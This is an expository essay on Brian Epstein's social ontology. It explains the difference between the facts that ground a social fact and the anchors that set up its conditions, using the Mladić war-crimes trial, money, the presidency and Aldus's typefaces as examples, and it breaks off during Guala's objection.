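# Grounding and anchoring: what makes social facts obtain and what sets up their conditions

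## Social facts and the two questions to ask about them

Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of social things such as money, marriages, borders, crimes and corporations. Some of its questions are about what it takes to belong to a social category, such as what makes a piece of paper a dollar. Others are about what set up the category with the boundaries it has. Brian Epstein, a philosopher at Tufts University, argues that these are separate inquiries into separate relations. On his account, the *grounds* of a particular social fact are the facts that make it hold, and its *anchors* are the facts that determine which conditions must be met for it to hold.

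### The judge's three questions

To introduce the difference, Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, asks the reader to imagine being a judge at the trial of Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army. The trial is at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars. The prosecution argues that Mladić is a war criminal because, among other atrocities, he ordered the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995.

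His lawyers can answer by arguing that he doesn't meet the conditions for being a war criminal. They might say that there was no massacre, that he did not order it, or that he ordered it on instructions from above. They might also say that his actions fall outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, or that Yugoslavia was not at war in 1995. Alternatively, they can argue about what the conditions are. They might say that ordering a massacre is not a war crime, that nothing a soldier does under orders is a war crime, or that only acts that benefit a state can be war crimes.

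Some of these claims help Mladić only in pairs. The claim that he was following orders helps him only if following orders keeps an act from being a war crime. A judge who hears that defence must settle both whether he was following orders and whether following orders has that effect. Evidence about the Bosnian Serb chain of command can settle only the first question.

Epstein denies that the lawyers are simply moving from particular claims to general ones, or from questions of fact to questions of law. His list includes the very general claim that there are no armed conflicts at all, yet this is still an argument that Mladić fails to meet a condition. Whether Mladić's actions fall under the tribunal's jurisdiction is also a question about whether he meets a condition, though courts would usually treat it as a matter of law.

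Epstein thinks the judge can't find out what the conditions are from the statute alone. Customary practice, earlier cases, treaties, administrative rules and the national laws of many countries also play a part. For example, he thinks the claim that only acts performed in a war can be war crimes is probably false, even though it sounds like a truism, and that assessing it would take empirical work on customs, enactments and past decisions.

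So the judge faces three questions:

1. Does Mladić meet the conditions for being a war criminal?
2. What are those conditions?
3. What makes those the conditions?

We are looking for grounds when we ask what the conditions for being a war criminal are and whether Mladić meets them. The conditions state in general what would ground the fact that someone is a war criminal, and the evidence about Mladić shows whether he has those grounds. Asking what makes those the conditions is looking for anchors. The two inquiries are easy to confuse because lawyers who dispute what the conditions are will usually have to bring evidence about what set them up.

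The real Mladić case contained both kinds of argument. To check whether the conditions for the crimes were met, the judges heard 592 witnesses over 530 trial days, according to the ICTY's *Trial Judgement Summary for Ratko Mladić* (2017). They found that Bosnian Serb forces had murdered several thousand Bosnian Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica, most of them within a few days in July 1995. Because Article 3 of the tribunal's statute requires an armed conflict, they also determined that there had been one throughout the period. The ICTY convicted Mladić of genocide, crimes against humanity and violations of the laws or customs of war, and sentenced him to life imprisonment. He died in prison in August 2026, aged 84, according to PBS News' *Ratko Mladic, ex-Bosnian Serb warlord who oversaw atrocities, dies in prison* (2026).

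On appeal, Mladić's lawyers disputed the facts. *Bosnian Serb general Mladic should be cleared of genocide, lawyers say* reports their claim that he was "not tied" to any of the Srebrenica deaths. They also argued that the trial judges had wrongly exercised jurisdiction over the crime of terror, according to the contents of the appeal judgement published by the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining cases. Terror here means attacking civilians mainly to terrify them, and the trial judges had found that Mladić's forces did this by shelling and sniping at Sarajevo. Whether a court may punish terror as a war crime does not depend on who fired at whom. In an extract in the IRMCT's *Foreseeability and accessibility*, the appeal judges refer back to an earlier case in which the tribunal had based its jurisdiction over terror on customary international law, which served there as what Epstein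 calls an anchor.

Courts have no reason to keep the two inquiries apart, though, and often they don't. The IRMCT's *Crime of terror* sets out the tribunal's standing test for which conduct falls under Article 3. Among other things, the conduct must break a rule of international humanitarian law, the violation must be serious, and the rule must be customary or meet the requirements for treaty law. A philosopher who wants to separate grounds from anchors has to sort these conditions, since seriousness is a feature of what the accused did and being customary is a feature of the rule.

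### What it is for one fact to ground another

A *fact*, for present purposes, is what a true sentence states: that a truck is red, that Mladić commanded an army. To say that a fact *obtains* is just to say that things are that way. A *social fact* is a fact that involves a social property, object or kind, where a kind is a category that things can belong to. That someone is a war criminal is a social fact, and so is the fact that a certain note is a dollar. (The sociologist Émile Durkheim used the phrase for something stronger, facts that are independent of individuals and constrain what they do. Epstein's distinction doesn't need that.)

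Nobody has drawn a precise boundary around the social. Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that many nineteenth-century writers treated the crowd as the model social object, while the philosopher Margaret Gilbert hesitates to count crowds as social, since many of them lack shared norms and commitments. War crimes and banknotes count as social wherever the boundary is drawn.

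*Grounding* is the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) begins with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Their striking, on this occasion, consists in picketing. Picketing and striking are still different things, since the drivers could have struck by obeying every safety regulation so carefully that little work got done. The picketing also doesn't cause the strike, which was caused by how the employer had earlier handled payroll deductions and benefits.

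Grounding is not causal. The causes of Mladić's being a war criminal include whatever led him to act as he did, while the grounds include the atrocities themselves. Timing does not reliably distinguish grounds from causes, because grounds can also precede what they ground. In Epstein's example, past votes of the Electoral College partly ground the fact that someone is President now. Philosophers disagree about whether grounding is a kind of explanation or a kind of determination that underlies explanations, as causation underlies causal explanations. Epstein accepts either description.

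A *full ground* suffices by itself, whereas a *partial ground* suffices only together with other facts. The picketing is a partial ground of the strike, because people can picket a company they don't work for. A full ground would have to include the fact that these picketers drive for this company. Similarly, the fact that Mladić gave a certain order is at best a partial ground of his being a war criminal, because whether he is one also depends on what the order was and the circumstances in which he gave it.

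Grounding is also *factive*: it relates only facts that obtain. If Mladić gave no order, then the order grounds nothing, which is why the lawyers' simplest denials would be so damaging if they were true. Factivity becomes more interesting when philosophers ask how things might have gone. They speak of *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways that things could have been, of which the actual world is one. Epstein states factivity for worlds: if one fact grounds another in some world, then both obtain in that world. On this reading, the signing of the Geneva Conventions cannot ground anything in a world where nobody signed them. (Some philosophers also make room for a non-factive sense of grounding, in which one can ask what would ground what.)

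Finally, on a common view, full grounds *necessitate* what they ground. If certain facts fully ground the fact that Mladić is a war criminal, then he is a war criminal in every possible world where those facts obtain. Necessitation is more disputed than factivity. In one alleged counterexample, Socrates' death seems to fully ground the fact that his wife Xanthippe became a widow, yet he could have died without ever having married her. A defender of necessitation can reply that the death was only a partial ground and that the full ground also includes the marriage. This reply is natural, but it makes full grounds bigger than they first appear, and someone might wonder where the additions stop.

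Necessitation isn't enough to define grounding, because one fact can necessitate another without explaining it. The truckers' picketing necessitates that two and two make four, as every fact does, but it doesn't explain why two and two make four.

If the atrocities, together with the armed conflict in which Mladić committed them, fully ground his being a war criminal, and if full grounds necessitate what they ground, then he is a war criminal in any world where those things happened. That includes worlds that have never had a Geneva Convention or an international court. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will want to include the conventions and the courts among the grounds.

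### Frame principles, anchors and a dollar bill

The judge's question about what the conditions are has an answer of a standard form. Take any social kind K, and let P1 to Pn be the properties that something needs in order to belong to it. The general statement is then:

> For anything x, if x has P1 to Pn, those facts ground the fact that x is a K.

Epstein calls a statement like this a *frame principle*, and the properties it lists are the *grounding conditions* for K. He admits that the form is a little too simple, because there may be several ways to qualify as a K. For example, a person might become a war criminal by committing an atrocity or by ordering one.

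An *anchor* is a fact that makes the grounding conditions what they are. Anchoring, like grounding, is a non-causal kind of making. A history of how diplomats came to draft a treaty would not by itself identify what anchors the kind *war criminal*, just as a biography of Mladić would not by itself identify what grounds his belonging to it. There is debate about which kinds of fact can serve as anchors, and *What is anchor individualism?* (2016) lists attitudes, conventions, conforming behaviour and acts of legislatures among the proposals.

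The simplest illustration is money, and it comes from John Searle, whose theory of institutions is the most influential in recent social ontology. Searle holds that people create institutions by collectively accepting rules about what counts as what. In *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, Guala gives the rule that a paper bill counts as money in the United States if the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued it. He calls one such bill Billy.

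| | War criminal | Dollar bill |
|---|---|---|
| The social fact | Mladić is a war criminal | Billy is money in the United States |
| Grounds | Atrocities he committed or ordered, in an armed conflict | The Bureau issued Billy |
| Frame principle | Whoever does such things in such circumstances is a war criminal | Whatever bill the Bureau issues is money |
| Anchors | Customary practice, treaties, past cases, statutes and more | People collectively accept the rule |

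In Searle's theory, when a community collectively accepts something, each member has an attitude of the form "we accept", which is more than happening to share a belief with the others. The members accept the rule, and they need not have any attitude toward Billy. A bill that slipped behind the press the day it was printed and that nobody has seen since still meets the condition.

Epstein calls the dollar a toy example. He does not believe that Searle's analysis gets dollars right, and he leaves open whether being a dollar depends on a thing's function, its features, or the process that produced it. Guala also criticizes the rule's wording. The euros in his pocket are money although the Bureau never issued them, so the rule gives the conditions for being a dollar, not for being money in general. The example still works as an illustration because it has exactly one ground and one anchor, and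 they are easy to tell apart. Social facts that people argue about are seldom this simple. For *war criminal*, both the conditions and the facts that set them up are long, messy lists.

### Where the distinction came from

Epstein drew the distinction some years before he imagined the trial. In August 2012 he posted a draft about two ways of understanding the idea that individual people make the social world. Epstein (2014), in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, divided all of social ontology into a "grounding project" and an "anchoring project". He gave the full treatment in a 2015 book, *The Ant Trap*.

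In *The Ant Trap*, Epstein thinks social scientists put people too much at the centre of their picture of society, as astronomers once did with the earth. They tend to assume that people make up a society much as ants make up a colony, which is the comparison behind the title, so that anyone who knew enough about the people would know everything about the society. His example against this is the United States Supreme Court. Nine justices constitute it, but they do not determine its powers or who its members are.

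Epstein blames the picture for a good deal, including economists' failure to build financial markets into their models before the crash of 2008. One can accept his distinction without accepting so large a claim. A more modest use of the distinction is to clarify the old debate over *individualism*, the view that the social world depends entirely on individual people. If he is right, the view has two versions, one on which facts about individuals ground all social facts and another on which they anchor them. Someone can hold one version without the other, as Searle does. Guala observes that Searle is an individualist about anchors, because people's acceptance sets up the rule, but not about grounds, because the Bureau's having issued a bill is not a fact about individuals. Pointing to the Bureau would therefore not refute Searle, who never held that facts about individuals ground all social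 facts.

Guala has many criticisms of the book but calls this distinction a very important contribution. It is more disputed in metaphysics, where several philosophers think that anchors are just more grounds. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three of the critics who reject a sharp division (Sally Haslanger, Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Schaffer) agree that there is a practical difference between asking what puts something in a social category and asking what set the category up.

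## Finding what makes a social fact obtain

### Choosing the fact

A search for grounds has to start from a fact, because grounding relates facts to facts. "What is a corporation?" is too vague, because someone who asks it might want to know what makes a corporation exist or what makes it true that a corporation has decided to buy a rival, and there is no reason to expect one answer to cover both.

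Asking what the corporation consists of doesn't help much. In *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, Epstein (2014) points out that a promissory note might consist of a blob of paper and ink, its wording, or the promise made in issuing it, among other things. He also doubts that it is grammatical to say that a fact, such as that Obama is President, consists of anything.

Even a small group presents many facts to explain. One example in *The Ant Trap*, which Epstein, in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, mentions again, is the intramural basketball team, which plays other teams from the same college. We could ask what makes each of these the case:

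- The team exists.
- Jane is a member of it.
- It is the team that lost last year's final, although every player has changed.
- It may play in the league.
- It won on Tuesday.
- It intends to enter the spring tournament.

A list of a team's players would not explain why Jane is a member or why the team won on Tuesday. Jane might be a member because she signed a form, and the win depended partly on how many points the other team scored.

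It is especially easy to confuse what makes a group exist with what makes certain people its members at a given time. Epstein (2018), in *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks*, objects that Searle's formula for institutions, on which one thing "counts as" another, conflates the two. The Supreme Court could lose all nine justices and get nine new ones later. On Epstein's view, it would still exist in between, when nobody constituted it, so facts about who the justices are can't be what makes it exist.

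Once we have a definite fact, such as that Mladić is a war criminal, we can replace the name with a variable to get the general form "x is a war criminal". This separates what matters to being a war criminal from what is peculiar to Mladić's case. The grounds of the fact about Mladić involve Srebrenica, but someone can be a war criminal without having been there. Some general forms also need a variable for time, such as "x is President at t", because people stop being President.

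### Separating grounds from causes

When we ask what made someone a war criminal, we will find causes as well as grounds. We can't tell them apart by asking what would have happened otherwise, as an example in Hawley's (2016) *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap* shows. A rabbit hops into the shrubbery because there is a predator about. It also hops into the shrubbery in virtue of its parts all moving there together. The predator is a cause and the movement of the parts is a ground, but the rabbit would not have hopped in if either had been absent.

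Hawley suggests that time separates them, but a ground can come before what it grounds, as the Electoral College's votes do. In another of Epstein's examples, a mark in the ground is a footprint at 5:06 pm partly in virtue of a foot's having struck the ground there earlier.

In the footprint case, the same event is both a cause and a ground. The foot's impact caused the hollow, and it also partly grounds the fact that the hollow is a footprint. If a sculptor had carved a hollow of exactly the same shape, it would not be a footprint. The walker's reason for coming that way is only a cause, because she left a footprint whether she was going home or running from a dog.

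A better test is to keep the candidate ground and change what led up to it. If the social fact still obtains after every such change, whatever we changed was only a cause. In Mladić's case, this rules out most of his biography as a ground. But the test doesn't always rule out what was in someone's mind. In Epstein's example of a law, whoever kills a person with premeditated malice is a first-degree murderer. The malice may well have caused the killing, but it also partly grounds the killer's being a first-degree murderer, since someone who killed by accident would not be one. Because the same fact can cause one thing and ground another, we have to ask what it is supposed to cause or ground.

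Social scientists mostly look for causes, so they can miss grounds that have no influence on anything they study. The political scientist Peter Levine gives an example in *is social science too anthropocentric?*, a blog post about *The Ant Trap*. The Supreme Court is in session only on certain dates, and the date depends on the Earth's movement around the sun. A researcher who models the Court's decisions might include the President's ideology as a variable but would never include the Earth's orbit, even though the orbit partly grounds the fact that the Court is in session today.

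### Alternative grounds, and how far down to go

A social fact can have more than one full ground. Epstein counts Bashar al-Assad, the former president of Syria, as a war criminal. Suppose that during the civil war Assad ordered both a gas attack on civilians and the torture of prisoners. If each order, in its circumstances, is enough to make someone a war criminal, then the fact that Assad is one has two full grounds. A court that acquitted him of the gas attack could still convict him over the torture. The armed conflict is part of the circumstances that make either order a war crime, not another way for Assad to qualify as a war criminal.

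We can check a proposed ground for being a war criminal by looking for counterexamples. If someone lacks it and is still a war criminal, we have missed an alternative ground, and if someone has it but isn't a war criminal, it was only a partial ground.

A long list of alternatives can also be a sign that we have treated several kinds as one. Epstein thinks it is clearer to say that *dollar*, *euro* and *money* are three kinds, each with its own conditions, than to say that a bill can be money in two ways, one through the Bureau of Engraving and Printing and one through the European Central Bank. Guala proposes that something is money if it serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account, whoever issued it, though Epstein doubts that this definition is right.

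Some of the grounds of a social fact are themselves social facts, so its grounds can be traced through more than one level. For example, the fact that the President delivered the State of the Union address at the Capitol holds partly because the speaker was President, which in turn holds partly because of elections across the United States. Epstein takes grounding to be transitive, meaning that if H grounds G and G grounds F, then H grounds F. The elections are therefore also among the grounds of the fact about the address.

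Non-social facts can also have more than one full ground. The fact that a computer screen is displaying a red square on a blue background is fully grounded by the arrangement of the pixels, and also by the power going through the transistors. Epstein thinks it has innumerable other full grounds. None of them is *the* ground, and which one we should give depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to know who may deliver the address, the fact that the speaker is President is enough. But an individualist who holds that facts about individual people ground all social facts has to look further than that fact or the vote of the Electoral College, because those are social facts too.

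However, the individualist can argue for all social facts at once instead of tracing each one down separately. As Epstein explains, individualists usually claim that fixing all the facts about individuals, everywhere and throughout history, would fix all the social facts. Philosophers call this *global supervenience*. It is weaker than grounding because it requires only that the social facts can't differ without some difference in the facts about individuals, not that the facts about individuals make the social facts obtain.

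### Leaving out the past, and leaving out everything but people

Whether a social fact obtains can depend on the past as well as on present attitudes. People who are impressed by how much of society rests on attitudes often list only what people think now. We can test such a list by looking for two cases that are alike in the present and differ only in their past. The economist Robert Sugden (2015), in *Ontology, methodological individualism, and the foundations of the social sciences*, imagines that the Mafia prints twenty-dollar bills that nobody can tell from real ones. Shopkeepers have the same attitudes to both, and the paper and ink are the same, but the Mafia's bills are not dollars, because of where they came from.

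On Epstein's account, the grounds of Obama's being President included his winning a majority in the Electoral College and taking the oath. If the electors had chosen someone else and a clerk had misreported the count, everyone might still have believed that Obama was President, but the first of these grounds would have been missing.

Sugden argues, against Epstein, that an economist explaining prices in a country full of perfect forgeries should treat real and forged bills as the same commodity, since both circulate as money. Sugden concludes that social scientists needn't take their categories from philosophers. That seems right, but the past is still among the grounds for a bill's being a dollar. The economist is asking about a different fact, that a bill serves as a medium of exchange, and people's present willingness to accept the bill may be the right place to look for the grounds of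 that fact.

The other common error is to assume that people are the only building blocks. In *The Ant Trap*, Epstein says that facts about Starbucks seem to depend on the coffee, the espresso machines, the business licence and the accounting ledgers as well as on the employees. A critic might object that only the employees *do* anything. Sugden thinks Epstein can reply that making an espresso takes operations by both the machine and the barista, and that there is no good reason to leave out the machine's properties.

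The fault shows here when a fact about the group changes even though the members' opinions and votes stay the same. Epstein's example is a vote by Microsoft's shareholders. If one investor with 60 per cent of the shares votes for a proposal and all the others vote against it, the proposal passes. If that investor had owned only 40 per cent, it would have failed, with every shareholder's opinion and vote unchanged. Someone might object that the shareholders agreed to count votes by shares. Epstein replies that this concedes the point, because they would then have agreed to a procedure whose outcome their attitudes don't determine.

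An individualist can try to save the thesis by counting more things as facts about individuals, such as what each person owns. Epstein accepts that some widening is fair, since nobody can trade without goods. But the individualist needs a principled limit on what counts. In a sense, each of us has the property of being such that Spain is close to default (Epstein's example, from 2012). If that counts as a fact about an individual, individualism no longer rules anything out.

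It is less clear how much damage the error has done. Sugden agrees that a legislature's decisions depend on voting rules that its members typically didn't make. But he points out that economists have studied such rules since at least James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's work in 1962, even if they repeated slogans about individuals while doing so.

### Stating the frame principle

Once we have collected the grounds, we can state the frame principle, which for presidents Epstein suggests is roughly this: if x is 35 or older, the Electoral College elected x within the past four years, and x has sworn the oath, then x is President of the United States.

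He means it only as a sketch, and its conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for being President. In September 1974 Richard Nixon was over 35, the electors had chosen him less than two years before, and he had taken the oath, but he was no longer President because he had resigned in August. Gerald Ford was President, though the Electoral College had never elected him. So the principle needs a further condition, that x has not left office, and an alternative for people who succeed to the presidency.

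The principle might say only that whatever is F is G, or it might say that a thing's being F *grounds* its being G.

| | Plain conditional | Grounding claim |
|---|---|---|
| General form | Whatever is F is G | A thing's being F grounds its being G |
| For dollars | If the Bureau printed z, then z is a dollar | The fact that the Bureau printed z grounds the fact that z is a dollar |
| What makes Billy a dollar | The Bureau printed Billy, and the conditional is true | The Bureau printed Billy |

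A grounding claim is stronger than a conditional, because a conditional can hold reliably even when the first fact doesn't make the second obtain. American law ensures that whoever is President is at least 35, but nobody is at least 35 in virtue of being President.

Epstein has written frame principles for presidents and for murderers as conditionals, but in *The Ant Trap* he states the principle explicitly in terms of grounding. Hawley thinks the conditional is enough. On her view, people may collectively accept simply that bills from the Bureau are dollars. Their acceptance makes the conditional true, so its truth is no accident, and the conditional together with the fact that the Bureau printed Billy grounds the fact that Billy is a dollar. Ordinary people therefore don't need to have views about grounding. But the rule about the President's age is also a conditional that law makes true,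 and it would be absurd to say that this rule and Ford's being President together ground his being over 35. Hawley would have to add something about which conditionals can help ground social facts.

Hawley also finds Epstein's vocabulary ambiguous. "Grounding facts" could mean facts that ground something, such as the fact that the Bureau printed Billy, or facts about what grounds what, such as the fact that the Bureau's having printed Billy *grounds* his being a dollar. She thinks that Epstein's term "grounding conditions" inherits the ambiguity, and that his descriptions of frame principles as "expressing" or "giving" these conditions do not remove it.

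Epstein admits he hadn't noticed the ambiguity, but says he always meant the facts that ground. In answer to another critic, the philosopher Mari Mikkola, he also explains how grounding conditions differ from a frame principle. The grounding conditions for being a war criminal are having done certain things during a war. The frame principle is the whole statement that, necessarily, anyone's having done those things grounds that person's being a war criminal. Different facts can meet the same conditions, so Mladić could have been a war criminal because of some other massacre without any change in what it takes to be one.

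This clears up the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that "grounds" has to appear in the principle. Epstein keeps the word because he thinks anchors set up a way for facts of a certain sort to be grounded, which a plain conditional would not express. Hawley can accept that something must make the conditional true without accepting Epstein's view of anchors. Whether "grounds" belongs in the principle matters because the regress argument, one of Epstein's arguments for keeping anchors out of the grounds, works only if what people accept is a claim about grounding.

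## Finding what sets up the conditions

### Asking why these are the conditions

A law might make anyone who kills with premeditated malice a first-degree murderer. Someone looking for the law's anchors asks why premeditation matters rather than, say, the victim's rank. Evidence about who killed whom doesn't answer that question. According to Epstein, the anchors of such a law in the United States include the enactment of statutes, the interpretations of judges and the record in the legal code.

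Anchors are easy to confuse with the reasons people had for putting them in place. In his short book *Social Ontology*, Epstein (2025) takes an example from Samuel von Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist. Pufendorf thought that property arises from agreements, often tacit ones, together with God's grant of the earth to humankind. He noticed that when nations began using warships, they also began making pacts about who controls which parts of the sea. The warships help explain why the nations made the pacts, but the pacts anchor the conditions for controlling a stretch of sea. If the nations had made the same pacts because of quarrels over fishing, the conditions would have been the same.

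To test a candidate anchor, Epstein suggests asking whether we would still have the kind if the candidate were different. He considers the theory that a community creates property by unanimous, explicit agreement. This fails for actual property, because nobody ever made such an agreement. People may not even be able to create property this way. If our ancestors had all signed a document about land, but we had forgotten it and never lived by it, the document probably would not settle who owns what today. If it would not, then even where people did make an agreement, the anchors include something that people went on doing afterwards.

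### Four ways to set up a kind

An *anchoring schema* is a general way that facts of some type set up social kinds. Most philosophers who have written about this propose just one.

David Hume's schema is convention, which he understood as a shared sense of common interest that leads people to act together. In Epstein's example, many communities once had the convention that the first person to occupy a piece of virgin land owns it. For Hume, first occupancy is the condition for ownership because people share beliefs about how practices involving it benefit them all. A particular person owns a field because she occupied it first, not because people hold these beliefs.

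In Searle's schema, collective acceptance sets up the conditions for social facts. Epstein illustrates this with his town's recycling bins, which are large blue plastic cans. Black cans would work just as well, but they are for other rubbish, and if he mixes them up, his neighbours scowl and the city can fine him. On Searle's theory, being a large blue plastic can on the sidewalk is the condition for being a recycling bin because the community collectively accepts that such cans are recycling bins.

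Searle can explain land ownership in the same way, by saying that the community accepts first occupants as having the status and powers of owners. He and Hume would then agree about who owns what and why, and disagree only about the anchors. We could decide between them by looking for a community that accepts the rule although hardly anyone there thinks it is mutually beneficial. If first occupants still own the land there, Hume's shared beliefs are not necessary.

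The twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis also explained conventions, but in terms of *coordination problems*, in which people want to match what others do and there is more than one way to do so. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem. People conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. In the standard example, a car on the left in France is on the wrong side of the road, and its being on the left grounds this fact. On Lewis's account, the left is the wrong side because French drivers keep right, expect each other to, and prefer to as long as everyone else does, even if none of them thinks the right is better than the left.

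The philosopher Ruth Millikan's schema starts from objects and how people copy them, not from attitudes. Epstein's example is Aldino, a slanted typeface that the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius commissioned from the punchcutter Francesco Griffo in the late fifteenth century. It was easy to read and saved space, so Aldus had it reproduced again and again. Epstein thinks letters are in Aldino only if they descend from Griffo's original punches and look enough like his, so identical letters that someone designed from scratch would not be Aldino. Nobody needs to have accepted a rule about what Aldino is, because the anchors are facts about the family of copies. The copies share certain features, and people kept making them partly because those features had made earlier copies work well.

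### Whether one schema could be enough

Epstein thinks there are many anchoring schemas. He admits that the claim is easy to trivialize, since we could use "or" to join several schemas into one, or split one schema into special cases. The serious question is whether the whole social world has the same sort of explanation.

Epstein's evidence includes two other things that started in Aldus's workshop. In 1501 Aldus began to print Greek and Latin classics as small, portable books, beginning with Virgil. Other printers adopted and modified his slanted letters, which spread through Italy and were later called "italic". Aldino, pocket books and italics all came from copying, but Epstein argues that they have different conditions and different anchors.

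| Kind | What something needs in order to belong | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Aldino | Descent from Griffo's punches and similar letterforms | People kept copying one family of letters because it worked well |
| Pocket book | The function of being easy to carry in a pocket, and probably some features of form (a small scroll is not a pocket book) | Several families of books lasted because people wanted to carry their reading around |
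| Italic | A slanted script style | Several families of letters had this style and lasted for many different reasons |

A Penguin paperback is a pocket book whether or not any chain of copying connects it to Aldus. Italic letters are still italic even though people now use them mainly for emphasis and not to save space. According to Epstein, this is because people respond most consistently to whatever the copies have in common. Appearance matters if the copies look alike but serve many purposes, and purpose matters if they share one.

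These conditions are only rough sketches, and someone could deny that pocket books are a real kind. Millikan gives a reason to deny it, though she was writing about biology. Other philosophers had suggested that unrelated species can belong to one kind if they evolved the same trait under similar pressures, as swimming animals did. Millikan objects that such species need not be alike in any other way. Members of a single lineage inherit many features together, so what we learn about some of them is a guide to the rest. If printers invented the pocket book independently, we have no such reason to expect their books to share anything except being easy to carry.

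Epstein replies that separate lineages can come to share more features. If predators evolve to chase swimmers, every species that swims faces the same new pressure. He thinks this happens even more easily in society, because people often care more about what a thing does than how it does it, so they treat all things with the same function alike.

Epstein's main reply, however, is that Millikan asks too much of a schema. No schema can guarantee that what we learn about some members of a kind will hold for the others. Even when the members are copies from a single family, such inferences will fail if circumstances are bad enough. He compares schemas to glues, some of which hold in cold climates but fail in hot ones. A schema only has to hold kinds together well enough for practical purposes in its environment. Millikan's schema generally does so in our world, but that is a contingent fact,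 and other schemas do so too.

This makes it harder to say when a schema has failed, especially as Epstein holds that a properly anchored kind is still a kind even if it is useless for generalizing. One answer, which he raises in the 2025 book, is to judge the method rather than each kind it sets up. A chemical structure might be too short-lived to figure in any useful generalization, but it could still be a chemical kind because structures of that sort reliably support generalizations. Similarly, copying could be a good way to set up kinds even though some of them are useless.

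Epstein says pluralists have to explain how each of their schemas can be sufficient, and perhaps also show that their list is complete. He also allows that schemas may overlap. Perhaps conventions set up kinds only because they reliably produce categories useful in explanations. If copying and lawmaking worked for the same reason, a single schema would underlie both.

### The same conditions with different anchors

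Aldino and italics show that kinds with similar histories can have different conditions. Kinds with different histories can also have the same conditions. A society with no written rules could have customs that forbid exactly the same foods as the kosher rules do. Both communities would forbid pork because it comes from a pig, and would forbid a lamb if the butcher killed it in the wrong way. Someone who knew the conditions could sort all the meat in both markets without knowing what set those conditions up.

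The anchors are different, though. For kosher food they include written law and the rulings of religious authorities. In the other society they might be the facts that people have always avoided these foods and that they reproach anyone who eats them. People within one community can also disagree about the anchors. As Epstein points out, the anchor of a dietary law could be what the clergy declared or what God decreed, and the grounds would be the same either way. A believer and an atheist can therefore agree about which items on a menu are kosher.

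So we can't work out the anchors from the conditions. We have to look at how people settle what the conditions are. If traders brought in an unfamiliar animal, people who keep kosher would consult texts and religious authorities about whether they may eat it. Members of the unwritten society could only look at what people already do and how they react when somebody cooks the animal.

### Marriage and the limits of the statute

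In many cases law and practice anchor a kind together. Statutes set out who can marry and how, but a law also needs support from outside the statutes. *What is anchor individualism?* gives the example of someone privately deciding that university presidents can perform marriages. This decision wouldn't give them the power, which would require both valid legislation and widespread recognition that the legislation is legitimate and binding.

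Practice can also supply conditions that a statute leaves out. In 1970 two men applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis. Minnesota's marriage statute did not expressly forbid two men to marry, so someone reading only the statute might have concluded that they met the conditions. The clerk refused, and in 1971 the state's supreme court ruled against the couple in *Baker v. Nelson*, holding that the statute used "marriage" in its common meaning, a union between a man and a woman. The court was interpreting a word, but the word's common meaning reflected what couples, churches and clerks had long treated as a marriage. In 2013 the legislature overrode this condition by statute.

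An analyst who reads only the statute can make the opposite mistake. If officials and courts have ignored a required formality for generations, it may no longer be a condition for being married, even though the statute still includes it. Whether it remains a condition depends on what else anchors marriage in that country, such as whether courts treat long disuse as cancelling a rule.

### One practice in both roles

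Practices can ground social facts as well as anchor them. The tarantella, a folk dance from southern Italy, is an example. If some people in Naples dance one tonight, their steps ground the fact that someone danced a tarantella tonight. Their dance also joins the long series of performances that anchor what a tarantella is.

Earlier performances had set the conditions for being a tarantella before tonight's dancers began, and tonight's dance adds only a little to those performances. So the account isn't circular, even though the dancers may seem to be making up the standard they meet. If they had stayed at home, nobody would have danced a tarantella there tonight, but the conditions for being one would be the same. The conditions might change if dancers everywhere dropped a certain step and taught their children to dance without it, but no single performance would change them.

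The same fact may therefore be both a ground and an anchor, so we have to ask what each fact is supposed to ground or anchor. It is a mistake to classify all practices as anchors and all physical features as grounds.

### Two kinds of individualism

*Ontological individualism* is individualism about grounds, and *anchor individualism* is individualism about anchors. If anchor individualism is true, once we have fixed everything that individuals in a community think and do, we have also fixed what it takes for there to be a dollar or a recycling bin, but not whether there are any.

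Epstein argues that these theses are in tension. Even if people's attitudes anchor the rule about recycling bins, the fact that there is a bin outside his apartment still depends on a blue plastic can, which is not a person or an attitude. Counting the attitudes as additional grounds would not help the ontological individualist, because the plastic would still be among the grounds. She has to restrict her thesis to other social facts, such as macroeconomic ones, or count having a blue can outside one's house as a fact about an individual.

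Whether anchor individualism is true depends on which schemas there are. Searle's theory implies it, but it is less clear whether the theory of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart does, because Hart thinks laws rest on regular conformity as well as on attitudes toward the rules. A regularity across a whole population isn't a feature of any one person, so we have to decide whether it counts as a fact about individuals. *What is anchor individualism?* argues that such facts fit individualism because they depend on what individual people think and do. That seems fair for customs. But Epstein thinks features of the environment can be anchors too, and the anchors of Aldino include the shapes of metal type and printed letters.

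Statutes raise a further difficulty for anchor individualists, who must trace the passing of a law back to individuals because it is itself a social fact. Epstein thinks that whatever grounds an anchor can take its place as an anchor, so an anchor individualist could replace the enactment with the facts that ground it, including how each legislator voted. But whether a bill has passed also depends on things like how many votes it needed, so she would have to show that facts about individuals ground the enactment completely. Anchor individualism about laws therefore depends on some of the ontological individualism that it seemed able to do without.

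### Guala's objection and Epstein's reply

Guala accepts that anchors and grounds raise separate questions but thinks that Epstein has given no good reason to believe in many schemas. He says that *The Ant Trap* hardly argues for them and that the paper with the Aldino example has interesting cases but no general argument. In his view, pluralism is tempting only because people easily confuse types with tokens. A *type* is a general category, and a *token* is a particular thing with a place and a date. For Guala, money is a type, while the dollar is a token because it began at a certain time and place and will one day end. Marriage is also a type, and marriage as codified in Italian law is a token.

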